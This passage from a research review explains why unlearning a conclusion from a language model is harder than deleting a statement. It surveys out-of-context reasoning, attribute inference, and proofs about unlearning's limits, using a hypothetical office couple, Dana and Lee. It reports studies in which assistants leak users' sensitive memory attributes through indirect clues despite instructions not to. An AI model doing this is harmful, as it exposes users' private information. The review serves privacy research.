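Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can learn a fact from training documents that only hint at it. They used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For each hidden fact, they generated training documents that depend on the fact but do not state it. They then asked the model questions that look nothing like those documents and that it can answer reliably only if it has learned the fact. The model had to answer without seeing the documents or writing out any reasoning. They call the ability to do this inductive out-of-context reasoning.

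In the best-known task, the hidden fact is the identity of a city that appears only under a code name such as "City 50337". Each training example gives a distance or a compass direction, usually between the coded city and a known one. A single distance places the city somewhere on a circle on the globe, such as all the points 16,900 km from Sydney. A second distance leaves the two points where the circles cross, and a third normally identifies the city. To make the task harder, Treutlein and colleagues used only known cities at least 2,000 km from the coded one and added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance.

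Researchers fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 examples for each of five cities. When asked which city a code name stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. They were also asked which of five dishes was common in the coded city, with the wrong options taken from nearby countries. Although no training example mentioned food, they gave the right dish a probability of 57%, compared with 20% for guessing.

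The other four tasks hide different kinds of fact:

| Task | Hidden fact | One training example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Whether a coin favours one side by 70% or 80% | The outcome of one flip | All models preferred the answer 80%, but more strongly if they had trained on the 80% coin |
| Functions | The arithmetic rule behind a random six-letter name | The rule's output for one input | GPT-3.5 could write down most of the simple rules but struggled with ones like $3x+2$ |
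| Mixture of functions | Which two of five rules produce the data | Three inputs and outputs, with no name for the rule | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| Parity | Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of a few variables is odd or even | GPT-3.5 gave the right value a probability of 80% on average |

The coin task shows that models can learn from evidence spread thinly across many examples. Heads is only 1.14 times as likely with an 80% coin as with a 70% coin, so an ideal observer needs at least 122 flips to tell them apart nine times out of ten. Treutlein and colleagues could still tell which coin a model had trained on from the probabilities in its answers, for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

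The fine-tuned models probably learned the hidden fact during training, rather than memorising the examples and combining them when a question came. To check, Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning up to 200 of the training documents in the prompt, again without letting it reason in writing. It did worse than the fine-tuned models on all five tasks, and it essentially failed on cities, coins and parity. If GPT-3.5 could not combine the documents when they were in the prompt, the fine-tuned models are unlikely to have combined them from memory just before answering.

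The inference is erratic, though. GPT-3.5 recovered the rule $x-1$ about 65% of the time but never learned to state $x+5$, answering $x+2$ or $x+3$ instead. Models trained on a coin with an 80% bias behaved as if the bias were over 90%. When the hidden city was Ankara, they answered Istanbul, even with distances to nearby Turkish cities, because earlier training had made Istanbul the likelier answer to almost any question about a Turkish city. A model with a strong expectation that colleagues are only colleagues might similarly fail to infer otherwise from the six threads.

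Later experiments, several of them by Betley and colleagues, widen the range of things that models infer. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that were trained to choose a risky option over a safe one and could sometimes report "I am risky". *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes two more cases. A model fine-tuned on insecure computer code described its own code as insecure, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in other ways as if it were the nineteenth century. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups self-descriptions of this kind with the city and coin results, since in both cases the model extracts a common pattern from many observations. Here the pattern is not tied to a code name, which makes these results a little closer to Dana and Lee.

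These experiments don't show how often models make such inferences in ordinary pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Each city had about 5,000 examples, all about the same code name, while Dana and Lee have six threads among thousands of unrelated messages. Every example in the city task also began with a note that the codes stood for real cities and that the assistant had access to their names, whereas a model trained on office messages isn't told that there is a couple to find. The models did worst on the mixture task, where the data had neither a name nor a hint.

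Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that realistic data would contain many irrelevant documents, although they think its variety could also help. They considered the models of 2024 unlikely to make the far more complex inferences that would matter for safety, but that judgement is now old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both attempted, which suggests that the ability improves as models do. However, a comparison of only two models, whose training differs in unknown ways, is weak evidence for a trend.

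### Personal attributes from ordinary text

The evidence is much stronger when the text is in the prompt. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight attributes, such as age, income and place of residence. In one example, a commuter complained about waiting for "a hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre. Across all users, GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the attributes, and one of its first three was right for 95.2%. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models cost a hundredth as much as human readers.

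GPT-4 reached 91.5% accuracy on relationship status, but it only had to infer the status, not the partner's identity, and the researchers had rated 150 of the 168 relationship labels in the two easiest of five difficulty grades. The answers counted as correct came from people who had read the same comments, with some help from search engines and forum names. The test therefore measures how well a model matches a careful human reader and leaves out anything such a reader would have missed.

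Staab and colleagues then removed the explicit clues with a commercial anonymisation tool, which deleted places, names, ages, dates and words such as "husband". GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Across the attributes they tested, accuracy fell by 41 percentage points on the easiest grade (from 85.0% to 43.9%) but by only 8 on the hardest (from 69.2% to 61.5%). Deleting explicit statements therefore does little to protect people whose text only implies the information they want to keep private.

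Conversations with chatbots give similar results. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and deleted messages in which people described themselves. Llama 3.3, an openly available model, still inferred their country (F1 score 0.86), gender (0.76) and age group (0.51). The country score may be inflated, because the filter looked for statements of age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity, so place names could remain.

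The model took technical subjects as a sign that the writer was a man and fluent English as a sign that the writer was American. It classified half of the women as men and did not correctly identify anyone aged 45 or over. Much of what looks like inference about an individual was a stereotype that happened to be correct. Unlearning that person's messages would leave the stereotype in place, so the model would keep making the same guess, right or wrong, about anyone with similar interests.

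Some studies measure inference together with the extraction of stated facts. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that a model's first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it extracted from 240 invented conversations about mental health. But speakers often stated their age or marital status outright, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the model infers unstated information.

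*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (Radway, Robert and colleagues, 2026) describes an app that sent 465 volunteers' calendars, contacts, current location and ten of their photos to two Llama models. The models made five inferences about each volunteer, who then rated them. The volunteers rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate and another 16.7% somewhat accurate. About one inference in nine concerned relationships. Contact lists can reveal these incidentally, because people often save a contact together with the place they know them from, so an entry can read "John Smith, Tinder". Some of the accuracy comes from vagueness, since nearly a quarter of the inferences concerned "you or someone close to you". Still, the data came from real phones, and the app had only minutes to examine each one.

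### Who two people are to each other

Few experiments address the question that matters to Dana and Lee, and models do badly on it. In *Who Are They to Each Other?*, Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) used 607 recorded conversations between pairs of strangers, friends, relatives, couples and co-workers. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini recognised 13 of the 51 couples (25.5%) from the transcripts alone. Its F1 score for couples, 28.0%, implies that it also mistook about 29 other pairs for couples. On the simpler question of whether two people knew each other, it was right 67.7% of the time, less than the 72.7% it would have scored by always answering yes.

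More capable models did not do better, and several versions of GPT-5.4 scored below GPT-5 mini. Guan and colleagues suggest that the task depends less on long chains of deduction than on combining faint clues from many parts of a conversation. Having several copies of the model debate or compete improved overall results slightly but worsened results for couples. People also found the task hard.

Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026) obtained a more favourable result in *FriendBench*, which used 20-second clips of friends and strangers answering the same kind of ice-breaker question. The best of 26 models was about as accurate as a panel of people, although the strongest models leaned towards answering "stranger". The two studies do not really conflict, because friends and strangers are easier to tell apart than a couple and two good friends.

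Both studies gave the model a single conversation, whereas the clues about Dana and Lee are spread across six. *DDRel* (2020), a collection of 6,300 film dialogues between 694 pairs of characters, groups scenes by pair because one scene is usually too little to go on, and human readers build up their picture from several. The low figure for couples therefore shows that the inference is unreliable from one conversation, but not how well a current model would do with all six threads. The threads also contain practical traces of a shared household, such as the plumber and the single hotel booking, which the recorded conversations may have lacked.

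### Assistants that give a secret away without stating it

Assistants increasingly keep a memory, a set of notes about the user that the system adds to later prompts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined the notes ChatGPT stores and found that 28% contained personal data as European law defines it and 52% contained psychological information. Most of the notes (84%) came directly from what users had said. Even if a memory holds only information taken directly from the user, the assistant's replies can let other people infer information the memory doesn't contain.

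Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, measured this with ten invented users. Each user's memory contained everyday facts plus three records pointing to one sensitive attribute, such as diabetes, pregnancy, a religion or financial trouble. The assistant answered routine messages about hotels, flights or dinners. A second model then read only the reply and guessed what was sensitive about the sender. Huang and colleagues counted only tasks that the assistant could complete without using the sensitive records, and they subtracted the guesses that would have been right anyway:

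$$\text{leakage} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i} I(y_i) - \max_{i} I(y_i^{\varnothing})\Big].$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_5$ are five replies written with the sensitive records in memory, $y_i^{\varnothing}$ are replies written without them, and $I$ is 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. One revealing reply among the five is enough to count.

When instructed not to overshare, GPT-6.1 Sol never named the attribute, but its leakage rate was still 21.0%, based on the reader's first guess. The rate was 14.6% for Sonnet 5.5 and 13.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which named the attribute in fewer than 1% of cases. A typical reply was a request to a hotel for a small refrigerator for medicine. More reasoning before the reply had little effect on GPT-6.1 Sol's leakage.

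Huang and colleagues also rewrote the records so that none named the attribute. For example, a tax record still listed insulin and glucose monitors but no longer mentioned diabetes. GPT-6.1 Sol's leakage under the cautious instruction hardly changed, at 20.6%. Without that instruction, the model named the attribute in 2.2% of cases, even though the word was not in its memory.

The test makes inference easier than usual, because the reader is a model instructed to look for private attributes and insulin is a far stronger clue than a week's leave in June. But it shows that any check that looks only for the forbidden statement can miss a leak. The assistant can reveal the information without inferring it, by passing on a clue that lets the recipient draw the conclusion, as it would if it told a client that Lee could bring Dana's laptop.

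### Supplying forgotten knowledge in the prompt

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that inference from the prompt can undo even perfect removal. In a process they call ununlearning, a user describes the removed knowledge in the prompt, and the model then behaves as if that knowledge had never been removed.

Their example is a model that has learned six simple features: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat. A cat that is big and striped is a tiger, and a big, striped animal that gallops is a zebra. Suppose the developer removes the concept of a tiger completely. The model must keep "big" and "striped", because it needs them for zebras, and it must keep "cat". A user can therefore write that a big striped cat is called a tiger, or by any other name, and ask questions about it. If $M$ is the original model, $\hat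 M$ the unlearned one and $\hat X$ a set of questions about tigers, then

$$M(\hat X) \approx \hat M(\text{prompt} + \hat X).$$

Exact unlearning does not prevent this. A model retrained without any examples of tigers would still have the features and could still follow the definition, and no unlearning method can remove more than such retraining does. Shumailov and colleagues similarly argue that a model without the word "bomb" may still know enough chemistry to help someone who describes one. They conclude that developers must also filter a model's inputs and outputs. They admit that filters have limits too, partly because it is hard to foresee what harmless pieces of knowledge will imply when combined, and partly because users can learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing.

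This argument relies on examples and includes no experiment testing how well a model works with a concept it knows only from a description. It is hard to dispute for a concept as simple as the tiger, but a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn may not fit into a prompt. Shumailov and colleagues themselves note that descriptions alone are not enough for every task.

They also limit the argument to dangerous or forbidden content and exclude unlearning for privacy. The exclusion makes sense when a user must already know the private fact to type it in. Somebody who writes "Dana and Lee are a couple" in a prompt learns nothing when the model repeats it. But a colleague who pastes in the six threads may have read them all without noticing anything, and could learn the secret from the model's answer. The company's unlearning would not technically have failed, because the colleague supplied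 the evidence, but it would not have protected Dana.

A model can also combine the two routes. If the company removes the conclusion but keeps the threads, the model may still be able to recall the threads from its parameters, write them out in its reasoning, and infer the relationship again without anyone pasting in a message. Treutlein and colleagues did not test this because they made their models answer without written reasoning, whereas many current models reason at length before they answer.

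## Why a conclusion is harder to remove than a statement

Unlearning a memorised sentence succeeds once nothing can bring the sentence back. A conclusion is harder to remove because the model, or anyone querying the model, can work it out again from facts the model still holds. How many of those facts must be removed depends on how the conclusion follows from them. The simplest case is a conclusion that follows by fixed rules.

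### Facts that follow from other facts

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, treat a model's knowledge as a set of triples, each made of a subject, a relation and an object. In their example, a model must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model also holds that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross. They connect these facts with a rule that applies to any three people $X$, $Y$ and $Z$:

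$$(X, \text{husband}, Z) \wedge (Y, \text{father}, Z) \rightarrow (X, \text{child}, Y).$$

Anyone who gets the two remaining facts out of the model can therefore work out the third.

Let $K$ be the set of facts that the model holds and $R$ the set of rules. The deductive closure $\Omega(K, R)$ is the smallest set that contains $K$ and to which the rules can add nothing new. To build it, one applies every rule to the facts, adds the results, and repeats this until no new fact appears. An unlearning method that removes a set of facts $U$ has deeply unlearned the target $k$ if

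$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

If the method removes $k$ but the remaining facts still imply it, Wu and colleagues call the unlearning superficial.

A method could meet this definition by erasing everything the model knows. Wu and colleagues therefore also define a minimal deep unlearning set. Removing such a set deeply unlearns the target, but removing only part of it does not. If no other facts bear on Wyatt's parents, the example has two minimal sets, with no logical reason to prefer either. One contains the target and Camila's marriage, and the other contains the target and Wyatt's father.

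The number of minimal sets of facts to delete can grow quickly with the number of ways to derive a conclusion. Suppose a fact follows from any of ten pairs of facts, and no two pairs overlap. Unlearning has to remove one fact from each pair, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ minimal sets. The removed facts may also follow from other facts. For example, deleting the name of Wyatt's father achieves little if the model retains the name of his brother's father. Wu and colleagues' search of their invented family network found between 6 and 17 minimal sets for more than half of the facts.

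Choosing the fewest facts that break every derivation can be very slow. It is a form of the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time. Wu and colleagues face a similar difficulty when they score an unlearning method, because they compare the facts it removed with the minimal set that those facts cover most fully, and finding that set can also be NP-hard. They therefore use sampling. They pick a random fact from each derivation, do the same for the derivations of the facts they picked, and then put back every fact that can return without making the conclusion derivable again. Repeating this gives a varied collection of minimal sets, which is good enough for a family of a hundred people.

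A faster algorithm would not solve the main problem, which is that even the best set usually contains facts that nobody asked to remove.

### From rules to clues

The rule about Camila has exceptions. If Wyatt is Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, Camila is his stepmother. Most everyday inferences are even less certain. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that no longer outputs the name of the person who runs a company. The model may still encode the facts that a certain person oversees the company's operations, attends its board meetings and signs its executive decisions. These facts support the conclusion that this person runs the company to different degrees, but none proves it.

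Wei and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a score. Every fact in the model carries a confidence, which expresses how strongly the model holds it. Let $G^{A}$ be the graph of facts that remain after an unlearning method $A$, let $e$ be the target, and let $f$ be a judge function that rates how strongly a set of facts supports a target. The method achieves $\gamma$-knowledge unlearning if

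$$f(G^{A}, e) \le \gamma.$$

The number $\gamma$ limits how inferable the target may remain. The result depends on the judge, since a more capable judge can infer more from the same facts. The definition assumes an adversary who understands how all the facts relate to one another. In practice, Wei and colleagues use a strong language model as the judge and check it against human experts. They can't list every fact a model contains, so they search for supporting facts using a public reference such as Wikidata, which would have no entry for Dana or Lee.

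For Dana and Lee, $f$ can simply be the probability that they are a couple. Suppose that this probability is 1% before anyone looks at the threads, and that each of the six threads is three times as likely if they are a couple as if they are not. Suppose also that the threads are independent, so that once somebody knows whether Dana and Lee are a couple, one thread gives no further information about the others. Bayes' rule then multiplies the odds by three for every thread. With $n$ threads,

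$$\text{odds} = \frac{0.01}{0.99} \times 3^{n}.$$

For six threads, the odds are 729 to 99, or a probability of 88%. The table shows what happens as the company deletes threads.

| Threads left | Ways to choose them | Probability that Dana and Lee are a couple |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 88% |
| 5 | 6 | 71% |
| 4 | 15 | 45% |
| 3 | 20 | 21% |
| 2 | 15 | 8% |
| 1 | 6 | 3% |
| 0 | 1 | 1% |

After the company deletes two threads, the probability of the relationship is still almost 50%. If it sets $\gamma$ at 10%, it has to delete four of the six threads, and there are 15 ways to choose them. The probability returns to 1% only if the company deletes all six. Deleting one thread only weakens the conclusion because no single thread is necessary, whereas in the Camila example, removing either premise stops the deduction.

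These figures are invented, and the result depends on how evenly the evidence is spread. A secret that rests on one strong clue is much easier to remove than one that rests on many weak ones. For example, if the hotel booking were 81 times as likely for a couple and the other five threads together only 9 times as likely, the probability would still be 88%, but deleting the booking alone would lower it to 8%.

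The threads may also not be independent. The laptop and the plumber may both mean only that Dana and Lee share a flat. Together they would then raise the odds by less than a factor of nine, so the starting probability would be lower than 88%. But deleting one of them would hardly reduce that probability further, because the other would still suggest a shared home.

The calculation also treats a deleted thread as if it had never existed. But if the model can give everyone's leave dates in June except Dana's and Lee's, the gap suggests that information about those two was removed.

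### Three ways to block an inference

Suppose a model has learned facts A and B and can infer C from them, but should not be able to reach C. Its developer can remove A or B, weaken the model's ability to draw inferences, or teach it an exception so that it infers C from A and B for everyone except the people concerned.

Only removing a premise can satisfy the two definitions above, because they concern which facts a model retains, regardless of whether it combines them. A model that can no longer reason, or that has learned a perfect exception, still supplies A and B, and any user who can reason can draw the conclusion from them.

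*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) presents DUMIC, a method for removing the premises that lead to a conclusion. In its example, a model should forget that Ron and Ginny Weasley, from the Harry Potter novels, are siblings. DUMIC searches for chains of facts that lead from Ron to Ginny by asking the model about each person it reaches. It also decodes names from the model's internal representations, because the model's answers leave some out. A language model then discards the chains that do not support the target fact. Finally, DUMIC computes a minimum cut, which is the set of facts that breaks every chain when removed and in which the model has the lowest total confidence. Computers can find a minimum cut quickly, unlike the solution to a general hitting-set problem, and the search takes 80 seconds per target on average.

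Suppose the model stores that Arthur is Ron's father with confidence 0.9 and Ginny's father with confidence 0.8, and that Molly is Ron's mother with confidence 0.95 and Ginny's mother with confidence 0.7. The cut with the lowest total confidence, $0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5$, removes both of Ginny's parents, which nobody wanted the model to lose. Confidence is also a rough guide to a fact's value, since a company may badly need a leave date that its model stores with low confidence.

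DUMIC can break only the chains it finds, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. It also treats a chain as broken once its weakest fact is gone, which is right for Ron and Ginny but fits Dana and Lee poorly. Their shared week in June is weak evidence of a relationship, with or without the hotel booking. A judge that assessed each thread separately might reject all six as too weak and leave them in place. If it accepted them all, DUMIC would remove at least one fact from each, such as Lee's leave but not Dana's. The model would lose less than if whole threads were deleted, but almost every removal would still take something the company needs.

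Weakening inference in general would make the model nearly useless, because an assistant must combine facts even to notice that a meeting on Tuesday clashes with a day off. It would be more sensible for the company to train the model never to speculate about anyone's private life. The model could probably learn this rule more easily than an exception for two people, and the rule would not single out Dana and Lee. But it suppresses the conclusion rather than removing it, and the model could still pass on a clue, as the assistants that Huang and colleagues tested did when they asked hotels for a refrigerator.

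The exception is the most attractive option in theory because the model would keep both its facts and its ability to reason. But neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and "infer relationships from such clues, except for these two people" is not simple. Training may therefore produce an exception that covers only the wordings used in training, or one that spreads to other pairs of colleagues. This argument is plausible but not conclusive.

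*SCOPE* (2026) proves part of this difficulty for image classifiers. When classes share directions in a model's internal representations, no fixed linear operation can delete some of them without damaging the others. The paper also describes an alternative, which is to erase only for certain inputs. The damage to the other classes then depends on how often the erasure switches on by mistake, and the success of the deletion depends on how often it fails to switch on. This can work well when something can recognise the inputs that should trigger the erasure, which is realistic for pictures of one class. For Dana and Lee, the switch would have to react to a question about whom to call if Dana falls ill, or who might know when her plumber is coming.

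Even an exception that works may change only the model's answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026; not the paper by Wei and colleagues with the same title) divides a model into a backbone, which computes internal representations, and a decoder, which turns them into words. A developer can make the decoder so insensitive to a concept that almost no information about it reaches the output, but the representations still carry at least a certain amount of that information. This lower bound depends only on the backbone.

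### Facts that connect to little else

Some facts may still be easy to remove. If a small group of facts has few links to anything outside it, a developer can delete the whole group. For example, if everything a model knows about a cancelled product comes from one project's messages, deleting those messages may remove every premise about the product and little else.

Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested a version of this idea. They trained six small language models on English Wikipedia, separating biology from other subjects to different degrees. They trained one model normally. In the other five, biology articles could change only a small reserved group of parameters during 20% to 100% of the training steps, depending on the model. They then tried to unlearn biology with three methods, none of which used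 any information about the reserved group.

With RMU and a weighted form of gradient ascent, the best-separated models lost about a quarter as much on other subjects as the ordinary model did at the same level of forgetting. With the third method, which pushes the parameters away from their old values, the loss was only 1.3 times smaller and the margins of error overlapped. The data and methods were the same for all six models, so the difference must come from the models themselves. However, Wybitul and colleagues point out that the special training may have changed more than the separation.

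In a study that measured connection differently, the effect of connection depended on the unlearning method. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, graphed which characters, places and events appear together in the Harry Potter books, and did the same for US senators on Wikipedia. They scored each question by how well connected the names in it were. Before unlearning, models answered questions about well-connected names correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. One unlearning method, which trains the model to give generic answers, weakened this correlation to between 0.16 and 0.33. Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other outputs reversed it, to between −0.14 and −0.25, so models then answered questions about well-connected names correctly less often.

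Shah and colleagues suggest that well-connected facts share parameters with many other facts in the forget set, so gradient ascent changes those parameters repeatedly. To test for causation, they rewrote questions to name more connected entities while keeping the meaning. Correct answers then rose from 11% to 69% under the first method and fell from 13% to 4% under gradient ascent. The extra names may also have worked as hints, which would explain some of the rise but not the fall. These scores measure only direct recall, and a fact the model can no longer recall after gradient ascent may still follow from other facts.

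These studies use "connected" in different senses. Wybitul and colleagues measure how far two subjects overlap inside a model, and Shah and colleagues count how often names occur together in a text. For an inference, the connections that matter are between the evidence and everything else the model should keep. Dana and Lee's relationship might look isolated in a graph of names, because few messages mention both of them. But the evidence for it is part of the leave calendar, the travel records and the list of panel members, which the model should keep.

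### No document to forget

Removing premises also requires someone to choose which ones to remove. There are 64 possible selections from the six threads, including none and all, and each has its own retrained model. By the calculation above, these models assign the relationship probabilities ranging from 1% to 88%.

If the company tried to delete every document that makes the relationship more probable, it would have to delete far more than six threads. Dana and Lee may often reply to the same invitations, leave meetings at the same time or recommend the same restaurant. Fifty such messages, each only 1.1 times as likely if they are a couple as if they are not, would raise the probability from 1% to 54%. Someone reading any one of them would have no reason to mark it as evidence.

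It might be better for the company to specify the outcome, by requiring the unlearned model to give Dana and Lee the same 1% as any other two colleagues. Wei and colleagues' definition permits this because it limits what can still be inferred without naming any documents. This requirement is probably the closest match to what Dana wants, but it does not determine what the model should keep. A model could meet it by losing only the six threads or by losing everything about Lee, so there is still no single retrained model to compare with.

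Yoon and colleagues extend their point about policy to methods that rely on knowledge graphs or deductive closures. The training data do not determine which rules count, how far to follow them or which consequences to remove. Even in Camila's case, where the choice of rules seems harmless, it determines whether her stepson counts as her child.

They also describe a case in which the developer knows exactly which documents belong in the forget set, but not everything the model learned from them. Suppose a developer trained a model on worked solutions to mathematical problems without permission. The solutions may have improved the model's mathematical reasoning in general. If so, a model retrained without them would lack that improvement, and a correctly unlearned model should lose it too. A test that uses only the original problems would not show whether the improvement was gone. This is the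 reverse of Dana's problem, where the conclusion is known but nobody has a complete list of the documents that lead to it.

### Impossibility results

Several proofs from 2025 and 2026 show that unlearning cannot be perfect under certain conditions. In all of them, the target is given from the start, so the difficulties they show would remain even if the company had settled on a forget set or a precise description of the concept.

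The proof in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* concerns gradient ascent on models that learned the same data in different orders. A model with a single parameter $\theta$ illustrates the mechanism. Let the loss on the forget set be $\theta^2$ and the step size 0.1. Each step of gradient ascent changes $\theta$ to $\theta + 0.1 \times 2\theta = 1.2\,\theta$. If one model starts at 1.0 and another at 1.1, the gap between them grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, from 0.1 to 3.8 after twenty steps. In the full theorem, any difference between the two models that affects their predictions on the forget set grows in the same way.

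The theorem assumes a linear model with more parameters than it needs, training in two stages, and an unlearning method that uses only gradients from the forget set. It does not cover methods that also use the retain set, methods that prepare for deletion during training, or certified methods that rely on greater access to the data. Long runs of gradient ascent ruin most models anyway, so the experiments with few steps, which used Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, are important. Each model learned the same four datasets in four different orders and then unlearned one. The effect on school mathematics accuracy differed by more than 20% between orders, and models that had learned the forget set last usually forgot it most slowly.

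In *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization*, Radić, Singhal and Sanyal (2026) prove a broader limit for methods that receive only the trained model and the forget set. In one of their examples, a program learns a threshold by returning the smallest number with a positive label. Suppose one dataset has positive labels at 3, 4 and 9, and another at 3, 8 and 9. Both give the threshold 3. Retraining without the 3 gives 4 for the first dataset and 8 for the second. In both cases, a forget-only method receives just the threshold 3 and the request to delete 3, so it has to give the same output, which cannot be close to both 4 and 8.

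Their theorem generalises this to $N$ datasets that produce the same model but whose retrained models are far apart. If an unlearning method barely changes a model when there is nothing to delete, its results must differ from retraining by at least about $\log N$, measured as a divergence between probability distributions. For a support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, the retrained models can be arbitrarily far apart, so no such method can guarantee any finite limit on this difference.

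The obstacle disappears if the model stores enough information about its training data. In the threshold example, a model that can handle the deletion of any $m$ points must store, up to a constant factor, $m$ times as much information about the data as the ordinary threshold does. Radić and colleagues conclude that a developer must either let the model memorise more or give the unlearning method another source of information. Memorising more is awkward when the purpose is privacy. Dana's company can take the second option because it still has its messages.

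Perfect concept erasure is a different goal. Here the aim is to transform a model's internal representations so that they no longer carry any information about a concept, such as a writer's gender. Let $X$ be the original representation, $A$ the concept and $Z$ the transformed representation. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) defines perfect erasure as $I(Z;A) = 0$, where $I$ is mutual information, and proves that

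$$I(Z;X) \le H(X \mid A).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the representation that remains once the concept is known, and it is the most information that anyone can keep.

For example, eight equally common representations, four from women and four from men, carry three bits of information. An eraser can pair each woman's representation with a man's and give both the same output. The four remaining outputs carry two bits and reveal nothing about gender. The eraser has to remove one bit because gender itself was one bit.

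This bound limits what survives erasure but does not rule erasure out. Perfect erasure is always possible if there are finitely many representations and finitely many values of the concept, there are more representations than values, each representation belongs to exactly one value, and the eraser sees only the representation. A representation of one of the six threads would not belong to exactly one value, since the same message could come from a couple or from two friends. The bound also counts bits regardless of their use, so losing a leave date counts as no worse than losing a misspelling.

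The most direct proof that erasure damages related knowledge concerns image generators. Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, represent a concept such as "horse" by the region of internal activations that occur when the model draws one. Let $\kappa$ be the share of that region that overlaps with other concepts, such as "donkey". Let $\varepsilon$ be the highest probability, over all prompts, that the model still draws a horse after unlearning, and let $d$ be the average shift in the activations for other concepts. Then

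$$d \ge \frac{\kappa\,(1-\varepsilon)}{L},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the probability of drawing something can change as the activations change. If there is any overlap, perfect erasure ($\varepsilon = 0$) and perfect preservation ($d = 0$) exclude each other. With no overlap the bound is zero, so clean removal remains possible.

The proof assumes that $L$ exists and that successful erasure moves every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. It also requires a regularity condition to infer average damage from overlap, because a region that covers most of "horse" may contain only a small share of the prompts for everything else. A shift in activations is also not always visible in the output, since a generated donkey can still look like a donkey after its activations change slightly.

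Experiments with thirteen unlearning methods agree with the bound. Averaged over five targets, no method both removed the target for more than 90% of direct requests and preserved more than 80% of its neighbours. The most aggressive method left 32% of the neighbours of "castle" intact, where the estimated overlap was 0.27, but under 2% of those of "dog", where it was 0.89. With the gentler methods, indirect prompts could still produce the target. A model that no longer drew a horse by name could still draw one for "a jockey at the racetrack". Wang and colleagues tested only objects, not people or styles, and their theorem does not extend to language models as it stands. The jockey example still resembles Dana's problem, because the prompt describes only the target's surroundings and the model supplies the target.

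## Unlearning tests on facts that imply one another

Several research groups have tested unlearning on facts that other facts imply. They remove a known fact from a model, then check whether the model, or someone questioning it, can still infer that fact from what remains. These experiments are closer to Dana and Lee's case than experiments on coloured digits or backdoors are, though none involves a secret like theirs.

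### An invented family with known rules

Wu and colleagues tested deep unlearning on EDU-RELAT, a dataset about 100 fictitious people. It contains 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts (each person's birth year, birthplace and job) and 48 rules for deriving one family relationship from others. Under one rule, if B's brother is C and C's mother is A, then B is A's child. Wu and colleagues had considered using real facts, but public knowledge bases had too many gaps. These sometimes listed one country as a neighbour of another, but not the reverse.

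They fine-tuned four language models on the dataset and then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time. Let $K$ be the facts the model held before unlearning, $U$ the facts that disappeared, and $U^*$ the minimal deep unlearning set that $U$ covers most fully. Two scores describe the result:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{|K \setminus (U^* \cup U)|}{|K \setminus U^*|}.$$

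Recall is the share of necessary removals that the method made. Accuracy is the share of all other facts that the model still knows. In the Camila example, each minimal set contained the target and one supporting fact. A method that removes only the target covers half of either set, so its recall is 0.5. If it also removes the fact about her marriage, its recall is 1. If the model also loses 140 of the other 698 facts, the method's accuracy is about 0.8.

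With a recall of 0.9, part of the minimal set remains, and the target can still be deduced using the rules. Wu and colleagues set their threshold at 0.8 for both scores. No method passed, even though one could have done so without deeply unlearning anything.

The best average result came from gradient ascent on Meta's open model Llama 2 7B. When recall reached 0.8, accuracy had fallen to 0.77, so forgetting one fact had erased roughly 160 others that the model should have kept. Negative preference optimization on the newer Llama 3 8B came close, with an accuracy of 0.74, and task-vector subtraction did somewhat worse on both models. The fourth method, Who's Harry Potter, lowers the probability of the words that an overtrained copy of the model favours. Its recall stalled at a low level however strongly Wu and colleagues applied it, because it doesn't change the probabilities of any other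 words.

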